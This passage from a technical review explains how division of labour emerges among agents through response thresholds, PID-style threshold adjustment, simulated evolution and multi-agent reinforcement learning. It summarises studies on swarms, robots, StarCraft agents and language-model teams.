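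Another option is to change the response formula. Kazakova and Sukthankar used a genetic algorithm, a form of simulated evolution, to choose weights and exponents for the stimulus and threshold. This improved the quality and stability of the allocation in their 1,000-agent patrol. However, the approach gives the designer more settings to tune, and values that suit one pattern of demand may not suit another.

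### Adjusting thresholds to demand

Threshold reinforcement causes lock-in because an agent's own work makes it more likely to repeat that work. Kebari and colleagues removed this feedback. They borrowed from the PID controller, a standard device for keeping something such as a temperature at its target, and changed each threshold according to the group's error:

new threshold = old threshold − K_P × F_P − K_I × F_I − K_D × F_D

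For the task of pushing east, F_P is how far the target is east of the tracker, and it is negative if the target is to the west. F_I is the running total of F_P, and F_D is the change in F_P since the previous step. The three K values, called gains, determine how strongly each term affects the threshold. If the tracker falls behind to the west of the target, every agent becomes readier to push east. If it overshoots, F_P turns negative and the thresholds rise again.

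The running total can grow too large, a problem engineers call windup. A big early error leaves a total that keeps lowering thresholds long after the tracker has caught up. Kebari and colleagues capped the total and used it only while the current error was above zero.

They set the gains by a standard method. With the other gains at zero, they raised K_P until the tracker oscillated steadily, then calculated all three gains from that value and the period of the oscillation. They tuned on a straight path and kept the same gains for four harder ones. The tracker still overshot somewhat at the corners of a zigzag, which they thought better tuning would reduce.

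On all five paths, the PID rule kept the tracker closer to the target than fixed thresholds, threshold reinforcement or either kind of individual range. The tests used swarms of 50, 100 and 500 agents, with 100 runs of each combination. In an example run on an S-shaped path, the number of agents whose lowest threshold was for north had a variance of 34.7 with the PID rule and 1.4 with threshold reinforcement. On a straight path, agents stopped changing in the last 100 steps under every rule, so the PID rule did not cause endless changes when demand was constant.

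However, this flexibility prevents agents from becoming lasting specialists. Every agent receives the same error and applies the same correction, so their thresholds for a given task move up and down together. The differences between agents come from their random starting values. An agent's threshold for pushing north changes by the same amount whether it has pushed north for 200 steps or never. This is an advantage when agents can switch roles without penalty, but a fleet that has to swap tools may lose more from switching than it gains from accurate tracking. Kebari and colleagues measured distance from the target and changes in the agents' favoured directions, not the number of task switches, so their results don't show whether it would.

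The rule also needs an error that can be negative. The tracking test provides one because north and south are opposites. Foraging and cleaning have no such opposites, and the usual stimulus cannot fall below zero, so thresholds would fall after every shortage and never recover. A designer would have to measure overshoot as well, such as the amount of food above a target level. The agents also need to sense the error of the whole group, which they received automatically in the tracking test.

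### Changing thresholds on real robots

Robots can respond to a shared need without the full PID calculation. In *Adaptive Foraging for Simulated and Real Robotic Swarms*, Castello, Yamamoto and colleagues had five small e-puck robots maintain a store of five food tokens. The stimulus was the number of tokens by which the store fell short of five, and each robot's threshold determined how likely it was to leave the nest and forage.

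While a robot waited at the nest, it repeatedly raised or lowered its threshold by 1, keeping it between 1 and 10. Raising the threshold was appropriate if the shortage had shrunk or stayed the same, and lowering it was appropriate if the shortage had grown. The robot's probability of continuing in its current direction rose by 0.25 if that direction was appropriate and fell by 0.25 if it wasn't. The robot needed only the last two stimulus readings, its current direction and that probability, and it exchanged no messages with other robots about who should forage.

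The researchers changed the rate of food consumption every four minutes, within a range of 0.0075 to 0.035 tokens per second. Over a 20-minute run, the swarm lost 27 tokens and had to bring in at least 22 to avoid running out. It succeeded in four runs out of five with changing thresholds but failed in all five with every threshold fixed at 3.3, although about as many robots were working on average.

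Part of the improvement came, unexpectedly, from robots spending less time stuck. Waiting robots often blocked others that were returning with food. Under the changing-threshold rule, the waiting robots lowered their thresholds when food ran low, went out to forage and cleared the way. With changing thresholds, each robot spent an average of 32 seconds stuck, compared with 187 seconds with fixed ones, although collisions were about as common under both rules.

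The crowded arena, which measured only 2 by 1.5 metres, may therefore explain part of the result. Castello and colleagues also did only five runs and compared their rule with just one fixed threshold. A lower threshold might have sent the waiting robots out sooner. The robots also relied on an external camera system to locate themselves and the nest, and on an external computer to track how much food was left. The experiment shows that robots can adjust how many of them work, but because foraging was the only task, it doesn't test whether specialists can change roles.

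All these remedies add settings that someone has to choose, and they may be unnecessary in a population with many spare agents. According to the 2020 work on individual ranges, fixed random thresholds are worth considering in that case. In some tests, fixed thresholds chosen by simulated evolution have done better than adaptive ones.

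## Evolving roles by selection

Simulated evolution can find good thresholds, or new rules, that a designer would struggle to work out by hand. A computer generates many random candidates, scores each in a simulation, and copies the better ones with small random changes to form the next generation. After hundreds or thousands of generations, the designer installs the best candidate in the agents, which usually keep it unchanged while they work. The designer doesn't need to know in advance which roles the team should have, but a badly chosen score or selection method can eliminate a role the team needs.

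### Setting up the process

Each candidate has a genome, the list of numbers or instructions that determines how agents behave. It may contain response thresholds, the connection weights of a neural network, or a set of if-then rules. Thresholds are easier to search because there are fewer of them, but they can produce only the behaviour that a threshold model allows.

In a homogeneous team, all the agents have the same genome, but they can still take different roles because they start in different places or encounter different conditions. In a heterogeneous team, each agent has its own genome. A designer can also give the whole team one long genome with a separate part for each agent, so that the agents differ but pass to the next generation as a set.

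Selection can act on individuals or on teams. Under individual selection, an agent with a high score, or fitness, leaves many copies, whatever team it belonged to. Under team selection, the team's fitness determines how many copies its members leave. Roulette-wheel selection, a common method for either, makes the chance of being copied proportional to fitness.

### How a useful role can disappear

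Suppose teams of ten agents forage for food and clean their nest. Each forager brings in 1 unit of food, plus 1 more for every cleaner on its team, because foragers unload faster in a clean nest. A team with five foragers and five cleaners collects 30 units, the most possible, while a team of ten foragers collects only 10.

Suppose that each forager keeps half of what it brings in, and the team shares the rest equally. In the balanced team, each forager gets 4.5 units and each cleaner gets 1.5. If individuals leave copies in proportion to their own food, the cleaners' share of the population falls from half to a quarter in one generation, and it keeps halving as long as every team has the average mix. The team's harvest falls from 30 to about 26, then 20, then 15, and approaches 10. By then each forager gets 1 unit, less than the cleaners got at the start. Team selection can prevent this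 if the copies preserve the balance, because a balanced team leaves three times as many copies as a team of foragers.

Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, produced a similar collapse in simulated teams of ten small robots. The robots pushed tokens to one side of an arena. One robot could move a small token and earned 1 point for it, but a large token needed at least two robots. The robots had different genomes, and selection acted on individuals. For the first 300 generations, a large token earned 5 points for each of the two robots that moved it, and teams collected a higher proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones. The researchers then changed the reward for a large token to 1 point for each of the ten team members. The total was still 10 points, but a robot could now earn its share while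 collecting small tokens for itself. By generation 500, the teams were collecting a higher proportion of the small tokens, and their total score had fallen significantly.

The researchers also compared homogeneous and heterogeneous teams under individual and team selection, with 20 runs of each combination on each of three tasks. When large tokens were available, homogeneous teams did best. With only large tokens, their best scores were up to 70% higher than those of heterogeneous teams. Selecting individuals rather than teams made no significant difference for homogeneous teams, because any successful member passes on the same genome.

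When there were only small tokens, heterogeneous teams under individual selection did best. This setup tested 1,000 genomes per generation, compared with 100 for homogeneous teams, and its advantage disappeared when the amount of testing was equal. Team selection worked badly for heterogeneous teams because a poor genome could survive by being in a good team.

Waibel and colleagues therefore consider homogeneous teams a safe choice when it is unclear how much cooperation a task needs. However, they studied only tasks that don't benefit from specialists. For a homogeneous team to have specialists, the shared genome must encode every role and a way for agents to choose among them, which may be much harder to evolve.

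Individual selection can also preserve a role if those who fill it are rewarded enough. In the foraging example, a single cleaner raises the harvest of an otherwise all-forager team from 10 to 18 units. If teams share all their food equally, the cleaner gets 1.8 units, compared with 1 for foragers in teams without a cleaner, so cleaners spread when they are rare. With randomly formed teams, they settle at about 44% of the population, which is close to the best mix. They can spread from very low numbers only if teams share more than about 56% of their food.

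*Evolution of heritable behavioural differences* (Vásárhelyi, Meszéna and Scheuring, 2015) uses mathematical models and simulations to show how an advantage for the rarer role can create lasting inherited differences, even though groups form at random. Random grouping still has a drawback for a designer, because with 44% cleaners overall, about one team in ten would have two cleaners or fewer.

### Evolving the thresholds of a whole swarm

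In *Analysis of Evolved Response Thresholds for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation*, Mathias, Wu and Dang (2022) avoided competition between teammates by using one genome for the whole swarm. In the moving-target test they used, each agent has a threshold for each of the four directions in which it can push the tracker, so the genome of a 50-agent swarm contains 200 numbers.

The researchers wanted the tracker to stay close to the target, travel the same distance as the target, and require few task switches. The second goal matters because a tracker could stay close while weaving from side to side. They used a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II, which compares candidates by dominance instead of combining the three scores into one. One swarm dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. For example, a swarm with an average distance of 0.2, a path-length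 error of 5 and 40 switches per agent dominates one with scores of 0.3, 5 and 60. It doesn't dominate a swarm with scores of 0.3, 5 and 20, which switches less.

In each generation, the algorithm pairs up copies of the existing swarms, exchanges some of their thresholds and changes a few others by up to 0.1. It then pools the old and new swarms and keeps those that no other swarm dominates, adding the next-best groups in order while there is room. If only part of a group fits, it keeps the swarms whose scores differ most from the others'. After 2,500 generations, Mathias and colleagues selected the undominated swarm that stayed closest to the target. They ran the process 32 times for each of six paths.

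The evolved thresholds never changed during a test, yet they kept the tracker significantly closer to the target than uniformly distributed thresholds or thresholds that changed with experience. In one run on a circular path, the average distance fell to less than a tenth of its starting value. The averages for thresholds evolved on a circle were:

| Agents | Average distance from target | Length of tracker's path (target: 1,500) | Time to evolve |
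|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.149 | 1,502.3 | 70 minutes |
| 100 | 0.119 | 1,501.8 | 88 minutes |
| 500 | 0.063 | 1,501.1 | 332 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 1,500.1 | 445 minutes |

The target moved 3 units per step, so even the smallest swarm was off by only about 5% of a step. The two larger swarms took much longer to evolve mainly because the researchers used 200 candidates per generation for them instead of 100.

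In one 50-agent run, the number of agents with a threshold below 0.20 for pushing east rose from 8 to 19. Only 25 agents ever pushed east during the test. All 50 pushing together could move the tracker twice as fast as the target, so evolution had produced exactly enough agents that pushed east to match the target's full speed, with no reserve. The eastward thresholds of the other 25 had no effect on the score, so selection had not tuned them to take over if some of the usual agents failed.

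The combination of thresholds within each agent also mattered. Shuffling the evolved thresholds for each task among the agents kept the same set of values for that task, but the tracker followed the target less accurately. Agents also switched tasks much more often on every path except the random one. A designer who evolves a good distribution for each task separately would miss this benefit.

### Choosing demand patterns to train on

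Evolving new thresholds for every pattern of demand would be impractical, and a designer rarely knows the pattern in advance. Mathias and colleagues found that thresholds evolved on a circular or random path worked well on all the other paths. One trip around the circle during evolution was enough, and thresholds evolved on a circle of radius 10 worked equally well on circles of radius 5 to 150.

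Thresholds that evolved while the swarm tracked a target zigzagging from west to east worked much less well on other paths. The target never moved west, so selection had no effect on the thresholds for pushing west. The zigzag also demanded only two combinations of pushes, and accuracy dropped when the researchers changed its slope. They conclude that a good training pattern needs enough demand for every task and a wide range of combinations. Similarly, when a swarm with six tasks tracked a target in three dimensions, thresholds evolved on a path that only went upwards did not carry over to other paths.

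Thresholds evolved on random paths were accurate but led to a lot of task switching, perhaps because the path was different each time the algorithm scored a swarm. If switching wastes time or energy, the circular path is the better choice.

These results show that fixed thresholds can cope with rapidly changing demand, but the tracking test made this easier than many real jobs would. Every agent sensed the target's exact position relative to the tracker, and all were equally good at every task. No agents failed or came into physical contact with each other. Among changing thresholds, the evolved thresholds were compared only with a form of threshold reinforcement, which tends to end in sink states. They were not tested against resets or the PID rule, so they may not be better than those.

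### Why specialists may fail to evolve

Selection does not necessarily produce specialists, even when it acts on groups. Duarte and colleagues simulated 1,000 colonies of 100 workers, with each worker inheriting its two thresholds from the colony's parents. Their standard score for a colony in each time step was

productivity = A₁^β × A₂^(1−β)

where A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of workers on the two tasks and β is the importance of the first. With β = 0.75, the best split is 3:1. But unless switching cost time, both thresholds evolved to about zero, specialisation disappeared, and the split stayed close to 1:1.

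The score explains much of this result. The two tasks together need about 67 workers. If those workers are split evenly, productivity is about 33. A 3:1 split would raise it to 38, but employing all 100 workers with an even split raises it to 50. The score counted work beyond what the tasks needed, so the colonies gained more from using idle workers than from dividing the work correctly. A designer who wants agents to meet demand should score the deficit, because a score based on activity can reward wasted effort.

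Even under a much stricter score, which cut the productivity of an evenly split colony by about 96%, the stimulus equation kept the colonies below a 3:1 split. They moved part of the way towards that ratio by evolving higher thresholds for the second task. Workers then started it later and did less of it within the simulation's 100 steps. In a longer simulation, the delay would matter less.

Specialists evolved when workers lost at least two steps each time they changed task. With a two-step delay and equally important tasks, about 56% of colonies scored above 0.5 on the staying index. Under the standard score, specialisation evolved only if switching would otherwise reduce a colony's performance by at least 25%.

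Sexual reproduction also worked against specialisation. Suppose one parent has a threshold of 10 for both tasks and the other has 40 for both. Their offspring can inherit 10 and 40, 40 and 10, 10 and 10, or 40 and 40. The first two combinations produce specialists, but workers with equal thresholds have no preference between the tasks. Colonies specialised more when workers inherited both thresholds from the same parent. Thresholds split into distinct groups less often when queens mated with more males (eight of ten runs with 5 males, five with 10 and two with 15), probably because a useful new threshold reached fewer of the colony's workers.

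An engineer can avoid this problem by copying complete sets of thresholds instead of mixing those of two parents, or by letting experience create the differences. In *Group size and labour demands determine division of labour*, simulated workers started without experience, chose tasks according to the group's needs, and became less likely to switch tasks as they gained competence. Division of labour emerged under every combination of settings tested, so the workers did not need to inherit different preferences.

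### Evolving specialists without a switching penalty

Fontanari and colleagues argued that the search method, as well as the lack of a switching penalty, had prevented specialists from evolving. Their groups inherited complete sets of thresholds, but roulette-wheel selection still made almost no progress because the groups' scores were too similar. If the best of 1,000 groups scores 0.50 and the average is 0.49, the best group will be copied only 1.02 times on average, and more than a third of the time it won't be copied at all.

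The researchers instead let the best group produce the entire next generation, with random changes to every threshold. This winner-take-all method reached the best possible score. When the tasks were equally important, 57% of agents worked on only one task throughout the 100 steps of the simulation, and more did so when one task mattered more. The groups reached a 3:1 split when that was best, without the stricter score that Duarte and colleagues had used.

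That split depended on allowing negative stimuli and thresholds, and on ending the simulation before the stimuli reached balance. When 75 agents work on a task that needs only 33, its stimulus falls from 10 to about −32 in 100 steps. Agents with thresholds below that level keep working the whole time. A negative stimulus could represent food stored for later, but a clean nest can't get any cleaner. If the work continues for long enough, the stimulus will fall below any threshold and the 3:1 split will end.

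Starting thresholds mattered too. When the tasks were equally important and every threshold started far below the initial stimulus, the groups quickly became all generalists. They got the same maximum score as groups with specialists, so selection did not favour specialists. The simulations show that specialists can evolve without a switching penalty, but not that they are better than generalists at splitting work evenly.

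All these groups started with identical thresholds. The earlier analysis by the same researchers showed that identical thresholds make the stimulus unstable if agents sense it too precisely. If each task needs a quarter of the agents and sensing is almost perfect, the population can alternate between half the agents working on each task and none working at all. Fontanari and colleagues averaged each task's work over time before calculating the score, so alternating would not lower a group's score. Duarte and colleagues ignored the first ten steps and multiplied together the productivity of each later step, so a single later step with no work on one task would reduce the score to zero. Duarte and colleagues' method is safer if a short interruption could do harm.

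Replacing thresholds with a neural network doesn't guarantee a better split either. In *Implications of Behavioral Architecture for the Evolution of Self-Organized Division of Labor*, networks that evolved without switching costs performed one task about three times as often as the other, even though an even split was best. They reached about 94% of the maximum score. A designer should therefore check which allocations an encoding can readily produce before attributing a poor result to the score.

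### Evolving the tasks as well as the roles

In the experiments on thresholds, the researchers had already defined the tasks. Ferrante and colleagues instead let evolution divide one job into parts. Teams of four identical simulated robots had to bring items from a source to a nest. The robots could move towards or away from a light, wander at random, pick up an item or drop it. The genome encoded rules that combined these abilities, such as "if you are near the nest and carrying an item, drop it with a probability of 0.8". Evolution could change a rule's conditions, action and probability.

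In one environment, the source was at the top of a slope. Robots climbed at a tenth of their normal speed, but an item dropped on the slope slid down and collected in a cache at the bottom. Selection rewarded only the number of items the team brought to the nest in 5,000 seconds. In 13 of 22 runs, the robots evolved to move most items in two stages, with one robot dropping an item down the slope and another collecting it. This never happened on flat ground, where dropping items saved no effort.

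The best evolved team retrieved an average of 135 items. A hand-programmed team of two droppers and two collectors retrieved 144, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evolved robots didn't have fixed roles. In one typical run, all four first went to the source, and after 500 to 1,000 seconds two were dropping items while the other two collected them. A robot that found items in the cache took them to the nest, while one that found none continued up to the source. The size of the cache therefore balanced the two roles without messages or thresholds. When the researchers put one set of evolved rules into 20 robots and enlarged the arena in proportion, the team retrieved 4.4 times as many items as the four robots had.

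Some runs, however, produced only generalists, while others produced robots that moved badly or kept dropping and picking up items in the wrong places. The researchers had used about three months of computer cluster time. The search was much easier when they supplied complete dropper, collector and generalist behaviours and only had to find the best mix. A designer who already knows how to divide a job can save a lot of computation by programming the behaviours and evolving only the mix.

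Evolution can also work on complete computer programs. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* describes Avida, a system in which programs copy themselves with random changes and compete for space. *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor and shifts in individuality* (Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues, 2012) used this approach and reports that adding a delay for switching between computational tasks led groups to divide the work. The programs coordinated by sending messages, using their positions, or passing partly finished work to one another.

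When the penalty for switching tasks was high, many of the programs could no longer perform tasks without other members of the group. An agent evolved under such conditions may fail if a designer moves it to another team, even one with a vacancy in the same role.

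## Learning roles by reinforcement

Agents that train together by reinforcement learning come to favour actions that brought reward. They can take on different roles even if they start out identical and are rewarded only as a team. Whether they do depends largely on how much of their policy they share.

### Shared and separate policies

In most recent work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The designer can give each agent its own network or have them all share one. A shared network learns from every agent's experience, so it usually needs fewer trials. But agents with the same network and the same observation choose each action with the same probability, which is a problem when they need to do different things.

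Suppose two agents earn 1 point if one forages and the other cleans, and nothing if they choose the same task. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) study this problem as the XOR game in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*. A shared policy that always makes the same choice earns nothing, and one that forages with probability q earns 2q(1 − q) on average, which is at most 0.5. With n agents and n tasks, a shared policy's best chance of covering every task is n!/nⁿ, or 22% for three agents and 0.24% for eight. Longer training can't raise these limits, because nothing distinguishes the agents from one another.

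Patil and colleagues had each agent draw a random number at every step and share it with the others. Each agent then took account only of teammates with higher numbers. Teams trained this way solved the game every time with two or three players, although a policy trained with two players and three actions failed when a third player joined. The agents divide the work at each moment but do not become specialists, because they draw again at every step and an agent that forages now may clean a moment later.

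Agents need random numbers only if they have no identifiers, and most engineered agents have at least a serial number. *Theory of Scene* (2026) tested language-model agents with no randomness in their output. When the agents had identical descriptions, they scored 0.7% on a task that required them to choose differently, but 100% on one that required them to agree. With numbered labels, they scored almost perfectly at every team size.

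An identifier lets a shared network behave differently for each agent, but the network still has to learn every role. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021), Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues had ten agents move to landmarks of their own colour without being able to see that colour. A shared network with identifiers did much worse once there were three colours, and enlarging it didn't solve the problem. The researchers suspect that training on one agent's experience overwrote what the network had learned for another. In *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), identifiers helped teams of five and eight agents in simulated battles but not a team of 27.

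Separate networks avoid this interference, but each learns only from its own agent's experience. In one battle with ten units of three types, Christianos and colleagues found that separate networks scored 72, a shared network without identifiers scored 129, and a shared network with identifiers scored 168.

### Who earned the reward

A team reward measures how well the group did but not what each agent contributed. Working out the contributions is called credit assignment. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, use a method that makes the difficulty easy to see. Their agents play several games from which the program calculates one credit per game, where R is the team's score:

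credit = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

If four games earn 90, 100, 100 and 110 apples, the credits are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. After the 110-apple game, an agent that stood still the whole time becomes more likely to stand still, and the busiest agent becomes more likely to repeat its work. Such errors average out over many games, but larger teams need more games. If all the agents contribute equally and independently to the variation in score, one agent accounts for 14% of it in a team of seven and 0.1% in a team of 1,000.

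A common alternative, QMIX, has each agent estimate the value of its own actions. A mixing network then combines these estimates into one for the team, Q, and training reduces the error

[r + γ × (best Q at the next step) − (Q now)]²

where r is the team's reward and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The team estimate can't fall when one agent's estimate rises, so each agent can choose the action it rates highest without consulting the others. The mixing network uses information about the whole game, but the agents need it only during training. Their allocation can therefore be emergent when they work, even though a central program trained them.

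### Moving targets and premature roles

Each agent's learning also changes the problem that the others face. In the XOR game, if agent B forages 90% of the time, agent A earns an average of 0.9 by cleaning and 0.1 by foraging. If B then learns to forage only 30% of the time, A earns an average of 0.3 by cleaning and 0.7 by foraging, so its best choice switches from cleaning to foraging even though the task is the same.

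Sharing one policy doesn't make learning steady either. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing the agents' identifiers stopped the drift caused by agents learning different things. But the updates remained noisy, because every small random change affected all the agents in the same way.

Agents can also settle into roles too early. Suppose the team earns 1 point when A cleans and B forages, 1.5 when they do the reverse, and nothing when both do the same task. If each agent keeps to its role in the worse arrangement 90% of the time, keeping that role earns either agent an average of 0.9, while switching earns 0.15, so each learns to keep its role. They discover the better arrangement only when both switch at once, which happens in 1% of trials. This may partly explain why Mieczkowski and colleagues saw narrow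 but less successful roles in larger kitchens.

Luck can determine which agent gets which role. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) describes four identical agents competing under four kinds of market conditions. One agent won a few early rounds in rising markets, and its preference for them grew from 0.25 to 0.42 after 50 rounds and 0.82 after 500. The other three specialised in falling, flat and volatile markets. The feedback amplified small early differences, as in threshold reinforcement.

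### Designs from 2020 to 2024

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *ROMA*, tried to let agents share learning while behaving differently. A shared network turns each agent's observation into a role, represented by three numbers drawn from a normal distribution. A second shared network turns the role into parameters for that agent's decisions. Agents with similar roles therefore act alike and learn from one another's experience. All the agents train on the team's reward through a QMIX mixing network.

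Roles produced this way were not very useful at first. On two of three test maps, the agents did worse than with ordinary QMIX. Wang and colleagues therefore added two terms to the error that training reduces:

total = reward error + 0.0001 × identifiability error + 0.01 × specialisation error

The identifiability error is low when an agent's past behaviour reveals its role, which discourages roles from changing at every step. The specialisation error is low when any two agents either have similar roles or behave differently, and it also discourages unnecessary differences.

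The researchers tested ROMA in battles from StarCraft II, a strategy video game. It did better than QMIX and the other methods tested, and the two added terms made more difference on maps with more than ten agents. On a map with ten units of three types, the version without these terms never won. With them, the unit that heals others acquired a distinct role first, followed by the two kinds of fighter, and the team won more often as these roles separated. But many roles lasted for only part of a battle. In a battle between identical soldiers, roles depended first on position and later on health, so that the healthiest moved forward to protect the injured.

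Later that year, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *RODE*, pointed out that finding good roles from scratch can be as hard as learning without roles. They made the search smaller by turning a role into a restricted set of actions:

1. For the first 50,000 steps, a network learns to predict how each action affects an agent's next observation and the team's reward. It represents each action as a list of numbers.
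2. A clustering algorithm groups actions with similar effects, such as attacks on the same type of enemy. Each group becomes the permitted actions of one role.
3. Every few steps, each agent uses a shared role selector to choose a role from what it has seen and done.
4. Until the next choice of role, the agent picks only from that role's actions.

Training uses the team's reward to adjust the role selector and each role's policy together. Six agents with 30 actions each have 729 million possible joint actions. Limiting each role to ten actions reduces this to 1 million.

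RODE did best on 10 of 14 StarCraft maps, including all nine hard ones, but usually learned more slowly on the five easy maps. When the researchers assigned actions to roles at random, or allowed every action in every role, RODE did no better than QMIX. The benefit therefore came from grouping actions by their effects, not just from having roles. A policy trained with six agents won half its games with 18, without further training.

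Christianos and colleagues instead decided before training which agents should share a network, a method they call selective parameter sharing. The agents first act at random. A program learns a short code for each agent that helps predict the agent's next observation and reward from its current observation and action. The program has no other information about which agent is acting, so the code has to capture how the agents differ. A clustering algorithm then groups agents with similar codes, and each group trains one network.

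In a simulated warehouse, 16 robots of two kinds scored 32.3 with this method. They scored 21.3 with one shared network and identifiers, 1.0 with the shared network alone, and 0.3 with separate networks, which rarely received any reward to learn from. The method also handled 200 agents of four types, for which training 200 separate networks was impractical.

However, it can only find differences that already exist. Identical agents with identical rewards end up in one group, even if the team needs some to forage and others to clean. In the 2023 work on network pruning, selective sharing beat ordinary sharing on only one of four StarCraft maps. It did not do so on the map with three unit types, where Christianos and colleagues had found a clear advantage.

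Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let the designer set how different the agents should be. Their method, DiCo, uses System Neural Diversity, the average distance between policies, as its measure:

agent's policy = shared policy + (target diversity / measured diversity) × agent's own deviation

Suppose the shared policy for two robots is to move at 0.7 metres per second, and the robots deviate from it by +0.1 and −0.1. Their diversity is 0.2. If the target is 0.6, DiCo triples the deviations, and the robots move at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second. If the target is zero, both robots follow the shared policy.

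In a game of tag, two chasers trained without a diversity target reached a diversity of 0.3, and both simply ran after the other player. With a target of 0.6, they learned to cut off that player's escape and earned almost twice the reward. DiCo can therefore help a team leave a poor arrangement that its agents settled into early. But the designer has to find a suitable target, and a high one doesn't guarantee that agents divide the work. When all the agents had to reach the same goal, forcing them to differ only gave them different ways of getting there. The main experiments used teams of only two to four agents.

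More recent methods still combine shared and individual parts. Patil and colleagues describe Kaleidoscope, which gives each agent its own learned mask over a shared network, and GradPS, which resolves conflicts between agents' updates. They object that both methods leave nothing random once training ends. This matters for interchangeable agents, but less for a fixed team, because a personal mask also identifies its agent. With language models, researchers can keep one large model unchanged and train a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, to alter its behaviour for each agent.

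### Eaters, cleaners and a nearly idle helper

Mao and Perrault used such adapters to train language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on three games. In Cleanup, seven agents share a river and an orchard, and apples grow only while the river is clean enough. The team's score is the number of apples eaten, so cleaning earns nothing directly. At each decision, an agent picks from a list of feasible actions, such as eating a particular apple or cleaning a patch of dirt, and ordinary software works out the steps to carry it out.

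The researchers compared private adapters with one adapter shared by all agents. The table gives average scores over 20 test games, with one training run per trained version.

| | Cleanup, apples | Overcooked, soups delivered | Commons Harvest, apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.2 | 76.6 |
| One shared adapter | 0.1 | 2.3 | 90.4 |
| A private adapter for each agent | 93.3 | 6.8 | 95.7 |

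With private adapters, the seven Cleanup agents split into three eaters, three cleaners and one helper that hardly moved. They had no role labels, and all seven received the same credit in each game. Mao and Perrault report about 57 to 60 apples for each eater. Three eaters at that rate would exceed the team average of 93, so these counts probably cover a different period. With the shared adapter, the agents sometimes collected around 55 apples during training, but soon all went back to doing the same thing. Even with private adapters, all seven ate apples and scores varied widely when the agents had to write out their actions instead of choosing from the menu.

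The Overcooked result shows why a good score is not evidence of cooperation. Each of two cooks could reach everything needed to make soup, but one did nearly all the work and the other chose to wait 72% of the time. Neither passed anything to the other. Although the second cook looks like a free rider, an agent that shares the reward without contributing, it may have contributed more than its waiting suggests, because the pair delivered 6.8 soups on average, while the cooks delivered four and two when tested alone. The agents did depend on each other in another kitchen, where neither cook could finish a soup alone. The trained pair delivered 7.6 soups there, and each cook on its own delivered none.

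Waiting can be useful. In Commons Harvest, apples stop growing on a patch once agents have eaten them all. Untrained agents emptied all six patches by about halfway through the game. After training, about two agents harvested while the rest waited, and 2.5 patches survived on average. A designer therefore can't identify free riders by counting idle steps. The nearly motionless helper in Cleanup might have been a free rider or spare capacity, and comparing the team's score with and without it would help show which.

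The results also depend on the random seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices. Over five runs with each of four language models, the models' average harvests in Cleanup ranged from 60 to 106 apples. For three of the models, the standard deviation was between about half and two thirds of the average. Mao and Perrault checked who ate and who cleaned in only one run, so another run might divide the work differently.

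### Specialists without a shared gate

Large networks often contain a gate, a component that sends each input to one of several specialised parts. Davtyan and colleagues asked whether separate networks could divide the work without one. Their DISCO method, short for distributed collaboration, trains the vision networks that fill in hidden parts of images. The networks start out identical and have no information about which of the six sources an image comes from. Each also has a router, a small component that chooses which other network to ask for help. Training repeats these steps:

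1. The program picks one network at random as the requester.
2. For each image, the requester's router chooses a helper.
3. The helper trains on the image.
4. The requester fills in the image alone and then again while reading the helper's internal calculations. It trains on the second attempt, but this does not change the helper.
5. The router receives a reward equal to the reduction in the requester's error.

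If a helper is slightly better at aerial photographs, routers send it more of them, and it improves further. Only the routers learn from rewards, since the vision networks learn directly from their errors. The images also don't change in response to the agents' actions. DISCO is therefore better evidence about how agents choose partners than about how they act together in a changing environment.

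The results for different population sizes were:

| Networks | Specialisation | Utilisation | Accuracy using the best network for each image | Images on which the routers agree on the best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.668 | 98% |
| 6 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.674 | 98% |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.678 | 88% |

Larger populations specialised later but ended up slightly more accurate. Davtyan and colleagues attribute the delay to choosing the requester at random, which gives each router an eighth of the training batches in a population of eight and a quarter in a population of four. With four networks, a network's average accuracy was 0.618 on its own and 0.653 with help from the network its router chose. The higher figure matched the accuracy of a single network trained on everything.

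This division of labour depended on a small penalty that the designers gave every router for sending too many images to the same helper. Without it, one network became the best on 90% of images within four passes through the training data, and specialisation fell to 0.08. Davtyan and colleagues repeated the four-network experiment in three shorter runs with different seeds. Specialisation was at least 0.92 each time, but one run left a network with only 2% of the images. It was therefore easier to predict that specialists would emerge than how many networks would receive a substantial share of the images.

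### From ten agents to thousands

Most of this evidence comes from teams of fewer than 30 agents, but some studies have trained far more. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) used two policies, one for each type of building, to control up to 1,000 agents. It reports that methods with centralised training are typically limited to a few dozen. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) trained 1,000 agents in 35 minutes on one graphics processor, and its model needed only eight more parameters for each extra agent. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) reached 10,000 agents in a simulated battle. *JaxMARL-BC* (2026) ran an economic model with up to 200,000 households at about 10 million agent steps per second. Yang and colleagues had already trained up to a million agents in *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent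 Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

These figures show that computing power no longer limits learning populations to a few dozen agents. They are much weaker evidence about whether thousands of agents can develop roles. The 1,000 building agents, for example, had two policies because the designer had defined two types.

Methods that save computation may also miss rare roles. *Mean-Field Diffuser* trains on about 100 of its 10,000 agents, and doubling that number did not significantly improve the average result. But if only ten agents had a particular role, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 90% of the time.

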